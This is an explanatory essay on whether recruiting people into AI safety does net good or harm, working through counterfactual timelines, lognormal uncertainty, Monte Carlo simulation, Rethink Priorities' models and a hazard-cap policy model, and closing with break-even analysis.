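Barnard suggested that uncertainty favours continuing, because a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A commenter thought programmes were often harder to stop, because people whose income depends on them are reluctant to end them. If so, the compounding that makes early recruits valuable also makes it harder to stop a field that turns out to be mistaken.

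### The world without the movement

Judging the whole movement is different from judging 20 more recruits, because the value of extra time depends on whether anyone uses it for safety. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* describes a hypothetical world in which nobody warned about AGI. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist, and language models arrive later, as dull office software. Progress is slow until large technology companies discover scaling and spend billions on much better hardware than was really available in 2024. It then becomes explosive, and safety work starts too late.

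The essay says its story isn't evidence, but the story does show that a later TAI date isn't worth much if the safety field also starts later. Suppose other people would have founded the same field some years later without the early advocates, and it would have grown equally fast. Then, counting only research, the advocates did good if they brought the field forward by more years than they brought TAI forward. If they started the field five years early and brought TAI forward by two, researchers gained three years, and the field is about twice as large when TAI arrives as it would otherwise have been.

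Getting language models earlier also gave safety researchers something realistic to study sooner. Suppose only the last five years of research count, and acceleration moves both the start and the end of that period earlier. In the example, the field then loses about 1,500 researcher-years instead of 2,126. There is still a loss because the field has had one year less to grow. If people join mainly because they see what the models can do, the field also grows earlier, and the loss could fall to almost nothing.

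Retrospective judgements from 2026 differ mainly in how much they attribute to the movement. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thought that the movement has probably done much more harm than good if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as its result. Oliver Habryka answered that anyone who counts harms that broadly has to count benefits the same way, including a long public record of concern about AI that people now draw on when deciding what to do. He still finds it plausible that the movement's net effect is negative.

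A broad account should also include money. A commenter on Matthews (2026), *The AI people have been right a lot*, notes that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which could come to about $37.8 billion. At $300,000 per researcher-year, 1 per cent of that would pay for 1,260 researcher-years. But the money would arrive late, much of it may go to other causes, and it exists only because Anthropic succeeded in building AI.

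A sceptic replying to Matthews doubted that the movement had made much difference. The sceptic argued that films had spread the idea of dangerous AI decades earlier, and that companies would have studied how their models work anyway because customers want reliable products. If this is right, early field-building did both less good and less harm than it would otherwise seem.

The best evidence that recruitment changed careers is a 2023 survey of a few hundred people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60 per cent of them named a programme funded by the grantmaker's team among the four main influences on their careers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey and concludes that the field wouldn't have grown nearly as much without active recruitment. The grantmaker and 80,000 Hours both have an interest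 in that conclusion, and people who named a university group as an influence might have joined the field anyway. The survey makes some compounding likely but can't show whether it was full or partial.

### Why the rate for 2010 has expired

The example resembles the field's early years, when it was tiny and TAI seemed far away. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 50 people in 2015, but a commenter who was involved at the time thought it had at most 30 researchers, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. A fully compounding recruit puts a field of 30 about 49 days ahead of schedule, compared with 29 days for a field of 50 and less than two days for a field of 1,100 that grows by 21 per cent a year.

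With 1,100 people and five years left, 20 new recruits make up for about 21 days of acceleration if they compound fully and 13 days if they don't. In the example, they made up for 19 months if they compounded fully and 7 weeks if they didn't. Someone who uses the old rate would therefore value recruits who compound fully at nearly 30 times their actual worth.

New recruits could be worth even less. One commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay expects that about half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research. Another replied that most of the value comes from helping people understand the situation, not from research. The essay's author added that recruits often do useful work within a year.

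Recruiting people to work on AI safety also speeds up AI less than it used to. In 2010, when hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI, one persuasive conversation could reach a future founder of an AI company. Now companies and investors pour money into AI without any encouragement from people worried about its dangers. One reply to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* is that future acceleration from recruitment should therefore be much smaller than whatever happened in the past.

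If *k* = 1 and a quarter of the recruits work on capabilities, 20 recruits today offset roughly 4 to 8 days of acceleration. By the earlier investment formula, a campaign would have to raise AI spending by about 5 to 8 per cent for a year to bring TAI forward that much. Hardly any campaign that recruits 20 people could do that, so such a campaign would probably do net good even if the early movement did net harm.

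## Why the answer can change sign

The conclusion that a recruitment campaign today probably does net good depends on a single guess for each input, and other reasonable guesses would imply net harm. Modellers often use Monte Carlo simulation to find out how much the guesses matter. A computer picks a random value for each input from a range the modeller has chosen, with likelier values picked more often, and calculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times. If 7,000 of 10,000 runs show a net benefit, the estimated chance of net benefit is 70 per cent.

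Judging a campaign means subtracting its harms from its benefits, and when both are uncertain, the difference can easily be positive or negative. Many other estimates keep the same sign however uncertain they are. For example, multiplying a risk by the share of it that a career removes always gives a positive number.

Suppose a campaign's recruits add about 300 researcher-years, and bringing TAI forward loses about 100. If the first figure is 1.8 times too high and the second is 1.8 times too low, the true values are 167 and 180, and the campaign does net harm. Errors of that size are common in such estimates. Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how far ChatGPT moved the date of AGI differed by a factor of about five.

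### The odds and the average

Suppose now that 300 and 100 are medians and that both quantities are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A lognormal quantity is always positive, and it is as likely to be at least ten times its median as at most a tenth of it. If the middle 90 per cent of each distribution spans a factor of 100, the benefit probably lies between 30 and 3,000 researcher-years, and the harm between 10 and 1,000.

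This case is simple enough to solve without a simulation. The spread of each logarithm, σ, is the logarithm of the range's factor divided by 3.29, so here it is ln(100) ÷ 3.29, or 1.4. If the benefit and the harm are independent,

chance of net benefit = Φ[ln(median benefit ÷ median harm) ÷ √(σ² of benefit + σ² of harm)]

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula gives Φ(1.10 ÷ 1.98), or 71 per cent. So even if the benefit looks three times as large as the harm, there is a 29 per cent chance that the campaign does more harm than good.

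The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), so the mean rises quickly as the range widens. The table shows the effect of widening the harm's range from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1,000 while keeping the same median.

| In researcher-years | Harm spans a factor of 100 | Harm spans a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90 per cent range of the harm | 10 to 1,000 | 3 to 3,200 |
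| Mean benefit | 800 | 800 |
| Mean harm | 270 | 910 |
| Mean net effect | +530 | −110 |
| Chance of net benefit | 71% | 67% |

Widening the range of possible harm hardly changes the chance of net benefit, but it makes the mean net benefit negative. The worst 1 per cent of cases then account for about 41 per cent of the mean harm. The mean net benefit changes sign when the harm's range spans a factor of about 820, and nobody could say from experience whether the right factor is 500 or 1,000.

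This mean is also hard to estimate by simulation. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would be about 270 researcher-years, so the estimated mean would often be positive by luck. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean would take about 600,000 runs. The chance of net benefit is much easier to estimate, since 1,000 runs give it to within about 1.5 percentage points.

### Which figure to use

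Someone who wants the largest average reduction in risk should use the mean, which counts a rare disaster in proportion to its size. If a funder supported thousands of unrelated campaigns like the one in the second column, two thirds of them would succeed, but the funder would probably still do net harm.

The usual objection is that the mean depends on extreme cases that nobody has any evidence about. Some may be impossible. If the harm consists only of lost research time, it can't exceed the 5,500 researcher-years that 1,100 people would work in the five years left. The wide range gives a 2.8 per cent chance of a larger loss. Capping both the harm and the benefit at 5,500 makes the mean positive again, at about +165. But a campaign that helped start a race between companies could do damage beyond the lost time, and then the cap would be wrong.

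This may explain some of the disagreement about early field-building. People who think warnings about AI led to the founding of OpenAI have a specific disaster in mind, and they assign a higher probability to extreme harm than people who think others would soon have founded a similar company. The two groups could agree that a typical campaign does good and still disagree about whether to run one.

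Some people would reject a 29 per cent chance of making a catastrophe more likely even when the mean is strongly positive, because they object more to causing a catastrophe than to failing to prevent one. That is a reasonable moral view, but in the first column, a funder who refuses every such campaign gives up an average of 530 researcher-years each time.

### Inputs that move together

The formula applies when the benefit and the harm are independent. But a campaign that reaches more people may attract both more researchers and more investors, so a large benefit tends to come with a large harm. With both ranges spanning a factor of 100, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms raises the chance of net benefit from 71 to 78 per cent, and a correlation of 0.9 raises it to 96 per cent. The correlation could also be negative, if some campaigns attract mostly careful researchers and others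 mostly ambitious founders. A correlation of −0.5 lowers the chance to 67 per cent. The mean net effect is the same in all cases.

The date of TAI also affects both the gain and the loss. Suppose a field of 1,100 researchers grows by 21 per cent a year, and a campaign brings in 50 fully compounding recruits but shortens the timeline by two weeks. If TAI is three years away, the recruits add about 200 researcher-years and the lost weeks remove 75. If it is ten years away, the recruits add 1,500 and the lost weeks remove 280, so the campaign is a net benefit in both cases.

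A simulation could mistakenly draw the value of a recruit and the value of a year separately. If the two dates are equally likely, a quarter of its runs would then give the recruits three years to work but the field ten years to grow. In those runs the campaign adds 200 researcher-years and loses 280, so the simulation would show a false 25 per cent chance of harm. Drawing the date first and calculating both values from it avoids this error.

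When a model multiplies inputs, correlations between them can change the mean as well. Suppose a campaign brings TAI forward by either one week or five, and each week is worth either 10 or 50 researcher-years, with even odds in each case. The mean loss is 90 researcher-years if the two are independent, and 130 if the larger shift always coincides with the higher value per week.

### Models with and without a harm term

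The career calculator in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* is very sensitive to its inputs, but its answer is never negative, because it only multiplies positive numbers and leaves out any harm from safety work. Correcting its default risk of catastrophe multiplies the answer by 33, while using a risk of 0.38 per cent, the estimate of a group of forecasters with strong track records, roughly halves it. The two cases in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* also leave out harm.

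Yudkowsky therefore objected to the calculator's structure, not its settings. He thinks a researcher is very unlikely to have no effect, and could easily do harm by exaggerating how much their work achieves, which gives people false hope. Michael Dickens added that work on today's models might crowd out research that matters more for superintelligence. The student's suggested correction, a 10 per cent chance that safety work does harm, assumed that the harm would be as large as the benefit. At that probability, the harm would have to be more than nine times as large as the benefit to make the mean effect negative.

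Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, includes backfire in a 2023 model of projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. In each run, a project randomly works, does nothing or makes things worse. A commenter on the career calculator listed the default settings for a small project on AI misalignment, which give it a 96.4 per cent chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, the chance that the effect is good is 70 per cent, and a bad effect is 30 per cent as large as a good one. With these settings, the possibility of backfire lowers the expected reduction in risk by only about 13 per cent. With the same odds, the project would increase risk on average if a bad effect were more than 2.3 times as large as a good one.

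When the model allows for a very long future, the mean still switches between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next. Such a project has an effect in about 5,400 runs per set, and the value of preventing extinction in those runs depends on how long humanity would have survived and how fast it would have spread through space. Rethink Priorities found that the mean stabilizes only after billions of runs.

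That instability comes from too few runs, so more runs can fix it. Correlations between inputs are a harder problem. The model draws every input independently, but its creators point out that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread quickly, the expected value of work on existential risk could become "massively negative". They had no particular reason to expect this correlation, but they couldn't rule it out.

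Rethink Priorities' newer model shows how much depends on attitudes to extreme outcomes. *How the Donor Compass model works* uses data from March 2026 to score several charitable funds twice, first by the ordinary mean and then with less and less weight on outcomes above the 97.5th percentile and almost none above the 99th.

| Fund | Ordinary mean | With the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---:|---:|
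| AI fund | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | −27 × 10³⁰ |
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 11 × 10³⁰ | −0.5 × 10³⁰ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The AI fund's mean is a small difference between two much larger numbers. Its best few per cent of outcomes contribute about +28 × 10³⁰, and the rest together contribute about −27 × 10³⁰. Someone who averaged the two scores, weighted by their confidence in each approach, would need to be 96 per cent confident in the ordinary mean for the AI fund to score above zero, but only 4 per cent confident for the biosecurity fund to do so.

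The second score seems too harsh as a guide to whether the AI fund does good. It discounts the best outcomes but counts the worst in full, so a fund with equally likely and equally large benefits and harms would get a negative score. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that the 2.5 per cent threshold is a judgement call. It also notes that the model assumes each fund becomes less effective as it grows, without distinguishing whether its projects more often do nothing or more often backfire. That distinction could matter a lot for AI policy, where one badly run campaign could damage the prospects of others.

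### One safety rule, three delays

Even a rule designed only to reduce risk can have an effect whose sign is uncertain. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses the takeoff model described earlier to study a cap of 4.9 per cent on the combined monthly hazard from the three leading AI companies. When the hazard reaches the cap, the companies must slow down and move the compute they save into safety research. The unknown is how productive that research is.

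| Productivity of safety research | Longest delay | Probability of catastrophe under the cap |
|---|---:|---:|
| As in the main scenario | 12 months | 65% |
| Half as productive | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter as productive | 52 months | 95% |

At full speed, the probability is 75 per cent in every row. The cap therefore lowers the risk if safety research is as productive as in the main scenario and raises it if research is half as productive. The cap can raise the risk because it limits the hazard in each month but not the number of months. A hazard of 4.9 per cent a month over 70 months (the 18-month takeoff period plus a 52-month delay) gives a 97 per cent chance of catastrophe.

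The sign also depends on what the modeller holds constant. To keep the full-speed risk at 75 per cent when safety research is less productive, Gan has to assume that the AI systems are inherently less dangerous. If the systems are as dangerous as before, halving research productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 per cent, and the cap lowers it to 88.1 per cent. Two people would therefore disagree about whether the same cap helps if one is confident in the 75 per cent figure and the other in the underlying danger.

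The effects of some other rules are much less likely to change sign. Gan tested each rule under ten assumptions about safety research, adjusting it each time so that it used a year of delay. The hazard cap's effect ranged from raising the risk by 24 percentage points to lowering it by 74. A pause that moved the freed compute into safety research lowered the risk every time, by 21 to 68 points, as did minimum shares of compute for safety and customers, by 15 to 71 points. In the main scenario, they raise the risk only if safety research achieves next to nothing. Anyone who doesn't know how productive safety research will be therefore has a good reason to prefer these rules to the cap.

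### Finding the input that decides

When the sign is uncertain, break-even values are often more useful than another estimate of the mean. The earlier campaign recruits 50 people and brings TAI forward by two weeks. With the table's starting guesses, and counting preparation as well as research, two weeks are worth about 32 recruits, so the campaign does net good. The third column shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, for the campaign to only break even.

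| Input | Starting guess | Break-even value | Plausible range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Returns exponent λ | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Value of preparation relative to research, *k* | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 to 1 |
| People in the field | 1,100 | 1,700 | 1,100 to 3,000 |
| Years until TAI | 5 | 3.2 | 3 to 15 |
| Date shift | 2 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 0 to 4 weeks |
| Recruits who would have joined anyway | 0% | 37% | 0 to 70% |

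Any input except *k* can change the sign of the answer by itself. Some are much easier to measure than others. For example, a training programme could check how many of the applicants it narrowly rejected entered the field anyway. If well over 37 per cent did, the campaign would probably do net harm on these guesses. A better head count would also help.

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that reverse the result. Raising *k* to 1 makes two weeks worth 42 recruits, and raising the size of the field to 1,400 makes them worth 40. Neither change alone makes the campaign do net harm, but together they make two weeks worth 54 recruits, and then it does. A simulation that varies all the inputs at once catches such cases if it handles the correlations properly.

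In the lognormal example, suppose a funder could learn a campaign's true benefit and harm before deciding whether to run it. With the narrower range for the harm, this would add about 130 researcher-years on average, because the funder could cancel campaigns that would do more harm than good. With the wider range, it would add about 620, because a funder who relied on the mean would otherwise run no campaigns. These figures are upper limits, since no study could reveal that much, but they suggest that finding out when campaigns backfire could be worth as much as running one.

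For Gan's cap, the productivity of safety research is the most important quantity to measure. Suppose a government promises to enforce the cap and not to delay any level of capability by more than a year. Without any safety research, just having the most advanced system in use would carry a hazard 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the main scenario's productivity, or 17 months in total. At half that productivity, the total is 34 months, but the takeoff period plus the permitted year lasts only 30.

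No policy can therefore keep both promises if productivity is below 57 per cent of the main scenario's, but a single policy can if it is 69 per cent or above. Under that policy, companies would spend the first year entirely on safety research, then develop AI at the original pace. They would own more chips by then, so they could do this with an eighth of their compute and use the rest for safety. Customers would get nothing until the end of the takeoff period and would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. If the government could rule out productivity below the main scenario's, a different policy would reduce that loss to 4.1 per cent. Even a rough measurement of productivity could thus be enough to determine whether the promises can be kept and how much customers would lose. Researchers would also need to learn whether safety methods still work on stronger models, because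 the 69 per cent threshold rises above 100 per cent if half of the knowledge stops being useful during takeoff.

### Clear assumptions or false precision

Rethink Priorities argues that people who decide without an explicit model still use one in their heads, where nobody can check it. Writing it down lets others see which assumption they disagree with and how much it matters. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives an encouraging example from California, where oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with old offshore oil rigs. With a model, the discussion moved to specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on the same plan. But nobody can measure the date of TAI the way people can survey the fish around a rig or get quotes for removing it.

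The case against these models is that their precise results can hide how little anyone knows. The career calculator gave its answer to three significant figures, although the student couldn't trace its most important input. Simulation can make this worse, because a smooth graph of 150,000 results looks like data even when every range behind it is a guess. Rethink Priorities itself warns that choosing a distribution can give "a false sense of confidence". Running more simulations makes the estimated mean more precise, but it can't correct a badly chosen range or add a harm the modeller forgot.

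Each side is right about a different kind of output. The lognormal example's mean of −110 researcher-years deserves little trust, because slightly different guesses about the worst cases would make it positive. A break-even value is more reliable, because it can be calculated without knowing the input's true value. A funder who doesn't know how many recruits would have joined anyway can still learn that 37 per cent is too many, as long as the other guesses are roughly right.
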